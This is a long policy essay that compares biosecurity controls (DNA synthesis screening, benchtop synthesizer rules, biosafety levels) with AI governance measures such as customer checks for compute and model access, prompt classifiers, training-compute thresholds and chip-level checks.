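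To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and will send test orders to check whether tools and suppliers catch them. The government is phasing the policy in over 340 days, so it takes full effect in October 2027. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding.

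The main advance over the 2024 framework is the testing, since suppliers previously vouched for themselves. Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called this real progress, according to a Chinese summary of *Science*'s coverage (王方, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*), but he added that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money for it. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder, but he considered the 50-nucleotide minimum too long and expected a heavy workload for universities' biosafety staff. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that biologists can alter pathogens in many ways without ordering DNA.

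A larger limitation of the policy is that private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that a quarter of the research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. NTI expects some suppliers to screen all their customers, but a firm that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy encourages screening for every order but doesn't explain how officials would achieve this, and a later president could change the policy.

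American money influences suppliers abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates that American buyers account for 30 to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the proposal to be adopted in 2027. Britain has voluntary guidance. China, home to about a third of suppliers, has no national rule, although large Chinese firms such as BGI belong to the IGSC.

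### Whether partial screening is worth much

IFP argues that screening can work even if a careless supplier would fill orders that others refuse, because a buyer who cannot tell which suppliers screen risks an investigation with every order. It compares this to LoJack, a radio transmitter that American drivers began hiding in their cars in the 1980s and 1990s so that police could trace the cars if stolen. Thieves could not tell which cars had a transmitter, and theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one.

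IFP and a consultant modelled an attacker who may give up, choose a supplier, get caught or try again. In the model, screening by a small minority of suppliers achieved almost nothing. The benefit rose quickly once more than 50 or 60% screened, and IFP set a target of 80% by 2030. These figures depend on assumptions about how easily attackers give up, for which there is hardly any evidence. A terrorist with one plan may be more patient than the thieves deterred by LoJack car trackers, who could steal another car in a different city the next day.

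The argument depends on secrecy, and IFP warns against publishing a list of the suppliers that screen. NSTM-6 works against this secrecy, because a university cannot restrict itself to Adherent Suppliers without knowing which firms they are. Anyone who learned the names could guess that an uncertified firm was less likely to check. This is a strong reason to extend the duty to screen to every supplier, since a list of certified firms would then not help anyone find a lawful supplier that doesn't screen.

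### The bills and the open letter

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. It would have the Department of Commerce require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers. It would also set up audits and tests with simulated attackers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The House has a bipartisan bill too, H.R. 10197. Neither had passed by 12 November, when NTI urged the sponsors to merge them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. If they have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

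California Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced AB 1864 in February 2026 to set similar rules within the state. Mehta and Hopkins's table of policy actions, published in October, lists it as a bill rather than a law. Gammack welcomed it but preferred a national rule, because suppliers would struggle with different requirements in each state.

An open letter published on 3 June 2026 asked Congress to act in its current session to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The letter argued that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of most people's reach. The cost of screening falls mainly on the companies that make DNA, which made the letter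 easy for AI executives to support. Heads of DNA companies also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI is a think tank that helped organise the letter.

### Knowing who rents the chips

Few developers own all the chips they use, and many rent them from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that these companies check who their customers are, as banks do. The checks would apply only to customers who rent enough computing power to train a model near the frontier, so a firm that hosts its website or trains a small model would be unaffected.

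Above that threshold, the cloud company would verify the customer's identity, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The government would develop the rules with the industry, raise the threshold as technology changed and seek matching rules abroad. Egan and Heim expected officials to learn who was training powerful models, possibly before the models were released. Officials could also use the rules to close a gap in the export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them.

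American policy had already moved in this direction. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly because hackers were renting American servers. The executive order of October 2023 added a requirement that the companies report foreign customers who trained large models that hackers could use. Commerce proposed a rule covering both requirements in January 2024, but had not completed it when the next administration revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

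Since then the United States has concentrated on China. In May 2025 Commerce abandoned a rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips and warned cloud companies that they might need a licence to serve Chinese developers whose models would support weapons programmes or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to rented chips, and Commerce later tightened its own rules on rentals in Asia. These measures require cloud companies to find out whether a customer is Chinese, but they don't give the government the overview of frontier training that Egan and Heim wanted.

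Such a scheme also seems unlikely to find many unknown developers. Amazon already knows that it rents tens of thousands of chips to Anthropic, and a company that builds its own data centre, as xAI did, has no cloud provider to report it. The scheme is most useful for identifying customers who hide behind a shell company or a reseller, but banks also find such customers hard to detect. It does little about someone who runs a downloaded model on eight rented chips, because any threshold high enough to spare ordinary businesses would be far above that.

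### Verified users and stronger features

Companies that sell access to models have started to check some users. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it considered potentially dangerous for hacking. Individuals could verify their identity to use the model for security work, and companies could apply for access for whole teams. If automated checks flagged an unverified user's request as suspicious, OpenAI could send it to a weaker model. In April it offered people who passed further checks a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security tasks. OpenAI still prohibits verified users from stealing data, spreading malware or testing other people's systems without permission.

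When Anthropic released Mythos Preview that month, it chose the customers itself, giving the model to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. This let them look for flaws in their own products before attackers had a comparable model. A gene supplier does something similar when it sells a dangerous gene only to laboratories it already knows. The unauthorised users who came in through a contractor's access showed that checking a customer does not control everyone the customer lets in.

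*Know Your Scientist*, a 2026 paper on biological AI tools, proposes a more formal scheme with three tiers. In the first, a university or company vouches for its researchers and takes responsibility for vetting them, so the tool's provider does not have to judge each person. In the second, the provider compares the sequences that the tool designs with known dangerous ones and uses software to estimate their function. In the third, the provider watches for behaviour over time that does not fit a user's stated purpose. For example, it would question a researcher who registered to design industrial enzymes but then spent weeks on proteins that help viruses enter human cells.

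The paper borrows this structure from the rules against money laundering, which also rely on checking identities, checking single transactions and monitoring accounts. It emphasises the user because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do from its sequence. It claims that institutions could start at once without new laws. That may be true of universities, which already have biosafety committees, but it leaves out anyone who works alone. The third tier also requires judgement, since a scientist who follows a surprising result into a new field would look much like someone who had lied on the form.

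Only the second tier of the scheme is specific to biology. Providers of general-purpose models could use the first and third. For example, a hospital could vouch for its security team. But most of what these models produce is text and code, and there is no database of dangerous sentences to compare it with.

### A prompt has no reference set

DNA screening works because dangerous sequences are a small part of what people order and experts can list many of them. About 1,400 known viruses, bacteria and fungi cause human disease, and IFP notes that a small fraction of these threaten public health, agriculture or national security. A voluntary consortium has already classified more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. The list has gaps, and researchers have shown that AI tools can redesign dangerous proteins so that older screening software misses them. But two suppliers with the same list and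 algorithm will flag the same orders, and NIST can test both.

The wording of a request to a chatbot may not reveal its purpose. Someone who asks how to get past a login page could be an intruder, a security tester or the page's owner, and a user can spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking questions. Developers therefore train classifiers, models that learn from examples to recognise dangerous requests. A classifier gives each request a probability of being dangerous, and developers choose the cut-off for blocking. A low cut-off also blocks defenders, as when the safeguards on closed models obstructed Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in.

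A cloud company knows even less about what its customers are doing. It can measure how many chips a job uses and for how long, and may be able to tell training from other work. It usually cannot see the data, and a contract or encryption may prevent it from looking. A weather model and a hacking model could have the same pattern of use.

DNA suppliers are moving towards the same difficulty. The standard due in October 2026 would have required them to flag sequences by function, whether or not they resemble anything on a list. Predicting function takes judgement, and prediction software will produce false alarms that nobody can resolve by looking up a name.

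### The base-rate problem

When bad orders are very rare, even an accurate check mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a supplier receives a million orders, one of which comes from someone planning an attack. If its check always catches a bad order and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag the one bad order and about 10,000 harmless ones, so any flagged order has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of being bad.

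| False-alarm rate (illustration) | Harmless orders flagged per million | Bad orders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 1 |

Reviewing the flagged orders in the first row at ten minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. Tired reviewers who have approved thousands of harmless orders may well approve the bad one too. The supplier needs fewer false alarms or more information about each flag. Making the check more sensitive would not help, because in this example it already misses nothing.

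Suppliers can manage this because a flag on a DNA order is often easy to settle. For example, the reviewer may see that the gene comes from a virus and that the customer works on vaccines against it. NSTM-6 may shift some of this work to the government. It requires verified screening tools to report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, in addition to the reports suppliers make about concerns they can't resolve. Unless NIST's procedures filter out routine orders, most of the reports investigators receive will be about legitimate customers such as vaccine researchers. Bank reporting has a similar problem. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, most of which will never lead to a prosecution.

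AI companies have too many flagged prompts for people to review. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At the rates in the illustration, that would produce 25 million false alarms and 2,500 true ones a day. A company can only respond automatically, by refusing the request or passing it to a weaker model, and harmless users are worse off as a result.

### What customer checks add, and what they cost

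Customer checks carry over from biosecurity to AI better than content checks do. A passport or a university post is the same evidence of identity or affiliation whether its holder wants a gene, a thousand chips or a model that finds software flaws, so an AI company can verify a customer without a list of dangerous prompts. An AI company also has far fewer customers than prompts. OpenAI can check a security tester once and rely on the result for thousands of requests, whereas a classifier has to assess each request separately.

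A customer check also reduces the false alarms that result from low base rates. If a second check is independent of the first and wrongly flags 1% of harmless customers, it would reduce the 10,000 false alarms in the illustration to about 100. Real checks would do better or worse depending on how often they flag the same harmless customers. For example, virologists set off the sequence check more often than other biologists but can easily prove who they are.

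An identity check provides a name, which may deter some people and gives investigators a starting point. Like the FBI's clearance for select agents, it cannot reveal intentions, and criminals can buy or steal a verified account. Companies that already know a user can also compare the user's activity with their stated plans, but only by keeping and reading their history.

Checking the identity of chatbot users seriously intrudes on their privacy. A DNA order can reveal a company's research plans, but people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics. A rule that tied every conversation to a passport would deter journalists' sources and people living under hostile governments, as well as attackers. Trusted access reduces the problem by asking for proof of identity only when a user wants stronger features. It still requires the company to collect identity documents, which are a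 target for thieves, and to monitor the people who provided them.

Screening also reduces access for legitimate customers. Those without a well-known institution, such as independent security researchers, new companies and scientists in countries whose universities the reviewer doesn't know, find it hardest to prove that they are legitimate. Large firms have an advantage because they can afford compliance departments, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening rules could entrench the biggest DNA suppliers in the same way. They recommend public standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers can buy good screening instead of building their own.

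IFP wants a credential that a biologist could earn once and use with both DNA suppliers and AI platforms, and Sentinel Bio is funding work on one. A shared system would save each company from repeating the checks and might reveal a suspicious pattern across several of them. But a scientist whom the system wrongly rejected could lose access everywhere at once, so she would need a quick way to appeal. The system's operators would also have a list of who works on dangerous biology, which would be worth stealing.

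In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio the day after NSTM-6 appeared, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say that nobody yet knows how to balance access and effectiveness across the biological supply chain. They regard DNA screening as the place to learn how to design customer checks, and they accept that it may one day protect less than they had hoped. These checks also require a supplier that can refuse a customer, but people can download open-weight models without applying to anyone, and a laboratory that owns a DNA synthesizer may no longer have to order from a company.

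## Benchtop DNA synthesizers and training-compute thresholds

A DNA supplier can screen only the people who order from it, and most laboratories still have to order gene-length DNA. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that sell it, about 70% of them in the United States, China and the European Union. The strategy's own assessment, done with research partners, also covered more than 200 other points where someone might stop an attack, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. Restricting the special mice that scientists use to study coronaviruses, for example, would only push an attacker towards a different pathogen, whereas almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires synthetic DNA.

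A chokepoint loses its value if people find a way around the controlled step, or if the step becomes so cheap and easy that far more people can do it. Benchtop synthesizers could let laboratories avoid DNA suppliers altogether. In AI, regulators watch very large training runs, but developers need less computation each year to train a model of a given ability.

### What benchtop machines can make

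Since the 1980s, laboratories have been able to buy machines that print short, single strands of DNA. Newer machines use enzymes instead of harsh chemicals, which makes them easier to run and may eventually let them print longer strands. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) describes one from the French company DNA Script that cost $292,000 and printed up to 96 strands at a time, each up to 120 letters long. Strands of this length are useful for diagnostic tests, but a typical gene has a thousand letters or more.

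IFP's survey listed four companies developing machines to print gene-length DNA. Two, Evonetix and Switchback Systems, had not announced a price or release date. Another, Telesis Bio, sold a $418,700 machine that joined short pieces of DNA but did not print them. Several other manufacturers made machines limited to sequences of fewer than 80 letters and had no plans to print much longer ones.

The market has grown since then. DNA Script has signed distributors for its machine in Latin America, South Korea and Japan, and promises laboratories there short DNA strands within a few hours instead of a long wait for delivery. In November 2026, Telesis Bio (2026) said its newer system produces DNA ready to put into cells in less than a day, using standard laboratory robots. These are the companies' own claims, and neither announcement reports how many laboratories have bought the equipment. In June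 2026, IFP still described the number of machines in use as small.

Forecasters disagree about when a single machine will print whole genes. NTI (2023) thought it very likely that machines would reliably make double-stranded DNA of 5,000 to 7,000 base pairs within two to five years, or by 2028 at the latest. The forecasters IFP consulted a year and a half later gave a median date of September 2028 for reaching 5,000 base pairs, with a good chance that it would take until 2030. They expected customers to buy only about 54 such machines worldwide, with a range of 11 to 172.

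Economics may also slow the shift to benchtop synthesizers. DNA suppliers already sell close to cost, and some below it, so a laboratory that buys its own machine pays a large sum up front to replace a cheap service. Its main gains are speed and privacy. Suppliers can also adopt the same enzymes and robots to lower their prices.

Laboratories can also bypass gene suppliers without printing longer strands. Monrad and colleagues report that new techniques for assembling genomes from short strands have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own. They now also want to secure the benchtop machines that make short strands. As far as they can tell, nobody works on benchtop security full-time.

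### Making the machine ask permission

Someone who owns a benchtop synthesizer still depends on its manufacturer. DNA Script's machine needs the company's own reagents, which are the chemicals and enzymes used up in each run. Some machines also need cartridges, software updates or repairs that only the manufacturer provides. Owners depend less on the manufacturer if their machine runs on standard chemicals that several firms sell.

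The 2024 American framework on synthesis screening relied heavily on this dependence on proprietary reagents. According to a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, manufacturers had to verify both the customer and the customer's institution before selling a machine. They also had to track machines that changed hands and sell proprietary reagents only to legitimate customers. The reagent rule covered even customers who had bought their machines before any checks existed, so a manufacturer that had sold a machine to an illegitimate customer could still refuse to sell them refills.

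None of these measures checked which sequences a benchtop synthesizer printed. NSTM-6, the national policy of November 2026, adds that check. NTI explains that a synthesizer must now not print any sequence unless a verified screener has authorised the job. The screener checks the sequence as it would check a mail order for DNA.

Manufacturers and security specialists had argued about whether to screen sequences inside the machine or on a remote server. Some customers work in buildings with no internet connection, or fear that a competitor could steal their designs in transit. But a machine that is always offline cannot receive an updated list of dangerous sequences, and nobody learns if its user repeatedly tries to print one. IFP recommended a compromise that the screening organisation SecureDNA had already built. The user sends the sequence to a central server from another computer, receives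 a digital certificate for that sequence alone on a small hardware key, and carries the key to the offline machine. NSTM-6 allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

The policy binds only buyers with federal life-sciences funding, and it applies only to new machines. 王方 reports that Gigi Gronvall pointed to the many machines already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins, but does not require it.

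Second-hand sales are a related problem. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, written before NSTM-6, recommends that owners report every sale or transfer to a government agency. It found that export controls were the only rules that applied consistently to benchtop machines. The United States and the Australia Group control exports of machines that can make DNA longer than 1,500 letters, far above the 120 letters that DNA Script's machine can make. Manufacturers also told IFP that they had unknowingly broken the export rules.

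### Thresholds in law

A compute threshold for AI works roughly like the 1,500-letter limit for synthesizers. Officials choose something measurable that roughly tracks what they are worried about, and anything above a set level gets extra attention.

| Law | Threshold (operations used in training) | What follows for the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
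| US executive order of October 2023 | More than 10^26 | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | More than 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Public reports on new models and reports of serious incidents, with further duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
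| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Similar duties, after the state amended the act to resemble California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Some researchers want outright limits on training compute, which none of these thresholds impose. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them specify numbers, and would prohibit training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The strictest would also require licences or monitoring from 10^22 operations, and would separately cap the computing that developers may use to improve a model after its main training run.

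The proposals differ by a factor of a thousand partly because nobody knows how much risk comes with a given amount of computing. An error in the threshold matters less if crossing it only requires a report. A prohibition set too low, perhaps at 10^24 operations, would stop many harmless projects, while one set too high, perhaps at 10^27, would permit dangerous ones.

### Why regulators count operations

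*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for the approach. Training compute is simple to calculate. Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At full speed, ten thousand of them would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about a year to reach 10^26. Real runs take longer because chips don't work at full speed throughout.

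A developer has to plan its training compute in advance, so it can estimate the total before training begins, whereas it can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. A cloud company can also confirm how many chips a customer rented without seeing the customer's data or code.

Training costs rise with the number of operations, and few companies can afford the largest runs, so a high threshold exempts small firms and universities. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler also consider the threshold hard to evade. A developer that uses fewer operations to stay below it will usually end up with a weaker model, which is less of a concern.

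Critics doubt that training-compute thresholds mean much. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the threshold of 10^26 operations in the American executive order arbitrary, and notes that some of the largest models of the time could already help with harmful activities although none had reached it. Most companies also keep their training compute secret, so the public figures are outsiders' estimates. A legal duty to report would end this secrecy, at least for regulators.

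Compute thresholds also go out of date quickly. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* described 10^25 operations as the frontier and 10^26 as beyond it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had already used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, released the month before.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. Like Koessler and colleagues, they would use it only as a first filter and choose safeguards based on tests of the model. Most of the critics' examples are weak objections to such a filter, because flagging a harmless model leads only to an unnecessary test. Missing a dangerous model that stays below the threshold is more serious, because the filter would not trigger any tests of it.

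### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

Developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so they need fewer operations to reach the same performance. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year. If the first model with that capability took T0 operations, then after t years a developer needs

T = T0 / g^t

The table shows the result for a capability that first took 10^26 operations.

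| Time since the first model | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The training compute needed for the capability falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after a little over two years if g is 3, and after about 15 months if g is 6. It falls below the California and New York threshold almost at once because it started there. A capability that first appears at 10^27 stays above 10^26 for about two years if g is 3, so a threshold remains effective for longer when officials set it well below the compute at which a dangerous capability first appears.

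Estimates of g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, vary widely. OpenAI researchers calculated in 2020 that the compute needed to match an early image-recognition model had halved every 16 months, which makes g about 1.7. In 2024 Epoch AI put the halving time for language models at about eight months (plausible range five to 14), which makes g about 3 (range 1.8 to 5.3). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 in January 2025. A g of 6 would mean faster progress than any of these estimates.

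GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3 allow a rough check on g. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that DeepSeek used about a sixth as many to train V3, released 21 months later. A sixfold fall over that period makes g about 2.8. V3 also did better on most tests, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 had probably fallen further.

These figures measure general performance, usually how well a model predicts text, and the compute needed for a dangerous ability such as hacking might fall at a different rate. Small developers may also gain less than the average. Researchers at MIT reported in 2025 that many algorithmic improvements mainly help large models, and that progress had been considerably slower for small ones.

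Heim and Koessler argue that this kind of erosion is gradual, so regulators have time to respond. That is true of better algorithms, but developers can also make models more capable in ways that bypass the training-compute count more abruptly.

### Distillation, run-time compute and GPT-5

A model distilled from a stronger one's answers needs far less computing to train, because it only has to imitate good answers that the stronger model can already produce. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions fine-tuned an open-weight Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on a set of competition mathematics problems.

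That fine-tuning used roughly 10^19 to 10^20 operations, at most about a millionth of 10^26. Most of the model's ability came from Alibaba's original training, and the gain was in one narrow skill, so the experiment does not mean that anyone can copy a frontier model in half an hour. Still, laws that count operations are poorly suited to this kind of fine-tuning. The EU Act counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic data, but generating even a large set of answers takes far fewer operations than training the model that produces them. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

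The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. That provision would have covered a large company's distilled model but not the Stanford one.

Developers and users can also spend more computing when the model runs. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and a user can have it try many times and keep the best attempt. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing per puzzle. The threshold excludes this extra computing because it happens after training. But it costs money every time, so an attacker who relies on it needs a steady supply of chips.

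Training methods have changed too. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in the main training run, since fine-tuning usually added about 1% and never more than 14% in the large cases they knew. They acknowledged that later improvements could help a model as much as five to 20 times more training compute would. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. In July 2025 xAI said it had used about as much compute on this stage for Grok 4 as on the main run.

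The EU and California count all the compute used to train a model, but the total is still an unreliable guide to the model's ability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, although GPT-5 is much stronger. On that estimate, a regulator who ranked the two models by compute would have examined the weaker one first. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning offered better returns on a smaller model, and that OpenAI did not have time to apply it at the scale of GPT-4.5.

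### Revising the number

The simplest repair is to change the threshold. The European Commission can do so without a new law, and California has told its Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027. Heim and Koessler point out that it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but it should rise if models at that level turn out to be harmless, or if cheaper chips bring in many small developers who can't easily afford to comply.

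As companies build larger data centres, a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers more of their ordinary products, but it can also miss capabilities that once took that much compute to train and now take less. In 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would catch a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. Such a relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload stable and its attention on the newest models, but it releases older capabilities from oversight even if they are still dangerous.

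DNA screening has gone through a similar revision, from checking stretches of 200 letters to checking stretches of 50. IFP reports that SecureDNA's software can screen strands of 30 letters with few false alarms. Each reduction covers more companies, since up to five times as many firms make short strands as make gene-length DNA. It also gives the screener less information, because a short strand is more likely to look harmless or to match many organisms.

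Lowering a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 operations would likewise require more developers to report, and a typical report would be less useful for identifying danger. But the length of DNA worth screening has a natural lower limit, because a sequence of only a few letters occurs in almost every living thing. Compute has no such limit, so regulators would have to decide where the burden outweighs the benefit.

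### Triggers based on capability or company size

A trigger based on what a model can do would cover a distilled model, and it would have ranked GPT-5 above GPT-4.5. But someone has to run the tests, and a developer that has not tested its model may not know that the law applies, so regulators still need a simple first filter to decide who has to test. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with test results to catch the most capable models, and with the number of users to catch the most widely used. The EU Act already lets the Commission designate a model below the 10^25 threshold on grounds such as its abilities and its reach among businesses.

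Company size is easier to check. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed going further and regulating the whole company, based on a trigger such as its spending on AI research and development. OpenAI would then face the same rules for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.5.

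Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. The AI company Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Spending is a better measure, but a threshold based on either would miss a small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model. Like a university with a benchtop DNA synthesizer, such a firm can do at modest cost what only a few specialists could do some years earlier.

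### Checks built into chips

The closest AI counterpart to a synthesizer that requires authorization to run would be a chip with the same requirement. Like benchtop synthesizers, advanced AI chips come from a handful of companies, which could build in the check before selling them.

Proposals differ in how much the chip would control. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to verify their location so that officials could detect chips smuggled abroad. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the owner regularly renews a licence. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit described a method for monitoring training itself, in which a chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would later give inspectors an account of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat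 small parts of it to check that the fingerprints matched. They could then confirm roughly how much compute the developer had used without watching the whole run.

Nvidia opposes controls that would let anyone disable a chip remotely, arguing in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and hostile governments. IFP's analysis of benchtop machines also treats tampering and stolen passwords as serious risks, and recommends independent security certification. A compromised synthesizer affects one laboratory, while a flaw in a widely used chip could disable hospitals, banks and cloud services at once.

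Benchtop DNA synthesizers are not yet as widespread as AI chips, which makes it easier to build in checks. IFP argues that working with manufacturers now is far easier than retrofitting thousands of synthesizers later. Nvidia has already sold millions of AI chips without such checks. These chips will wear out or become obsolete within some years, but until then their owners can train and run models on them.

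A synthesizer's screening system can block a particular job by checking it against a list of dangerous sequences. A chip could report how many operations it has performed, or which weights it has worked on, but no comparable list exists for identifying a dangerous model from its weights. A chip check could enforce a compute threshold, including the outright limits in some proposed treaties, but it would have the same weaknesses as the threshold.

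### Refills

Benchtop DNA synthesizers use up reagents (chemicals or enzymes) with every strand they print, so a manufacturer that has sold a machine to the wrong person can still refuse to sell refills. It can also make older machines that lack screening less useful by ending production of their reagents. Suppliers therefore have repeated chances to intervene after a sale, though this control weakens if other firms copy the reagents or the buyer has stockpiled them.

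Unlike a benchtop DNA synthesizer, a trained model does not depend on continuing supplies from its developer. Someone who has downloaded the weights needs chips and electricity to run them, but the chips are not used up and the electricity comes from an ordinary supplier who knows nothing about the model. A compute threshold can therefore require a developer to test or report before release, but it has no effect on copies already released. A cloud company can cut off a customer who rents chips, but no supplier can do the same to someone who owns a suitable server.

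## Laboratory containment levels and AI safety levels

Compute and capability thresholds identify the models that need extra care, but they don't specify what a developer should do with them. Laboratories that work with pathogens assess how dangerous the planned work is and then follow one of four standard biosafety levels, which cover staff practices, equipment and the building. Anthropic said in 2023 that its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were "modeled loosely" on these.

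### What the four biosafety levels require

| Level | Typical agents | Practices and equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, such as harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary good practice, such as washing hands and cleaning benches | A room with a door and a sink |
| BSL-2 | Agents of moderate risk that mostly spread through swallowing, cuts or splashes, such as *Salmonella* | Trained staff, restricted access, and a safety cabinet for work that could throw droplets into the air | Self-closing doors and a way to sterilise waste |
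| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when someone inhales them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | A safety cabinet for all open work with the agent, protective clothing, and respirators if needed | Two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows inwards and does not recirculate |
| BSL-4 | Exotic agents that often kill and usually have no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | A change of clothes on entry, a shower on exit, and sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply | A separate building or isolated zone with its own ventilation and waste treatment |

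Each level adds to the one below. A safety cabinet is a ventilated workbench that draws air away from the worker and filters it.

The American reference on these levels is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, published jointly by CDC and NIH. The first edition appeared in 1984, and more than 200 specialists contributed to the sixth. CDC describes it as advice, not regulation, but recognises that some people use it as regulation. It is influential because funders and the Federal Select Agent Program refer to it. In a presentation of the same title, Potts, an official in the field, calls the guidelines performance-based, meaning that they focus on the protection a laboratory should achieve and leave it some choice of method.

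A laboratory chooses its biosafety level through a risk assessment. Suppose a hospital wants to test patients' sputum for tuberculosis. Its staff first consider the bacterium, which can infect someone who inhales a few cells, and then the procedures they plan to use. Smearing sputum on a slide exposes them to few bacteria, while growing a culture greatly multiplies the bacteria. The manual therefore recommends BSL-2 for handling specimens in ways that create no aerosol and BSL-3 for work with cultures. A biosafety professional or committee reviews the choice, and the laboratory checks that its staff and equipment are adequate. It repeats the assessment as the work changes.

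The manual's summary statements for known agents give most laboratories a starting point. A statement typically covers past laboratory infections, how the agent spreads in nature, which procedures are most hazardous, and the recommended containment. CDC says no single document could identify every combination of risks and precautions.

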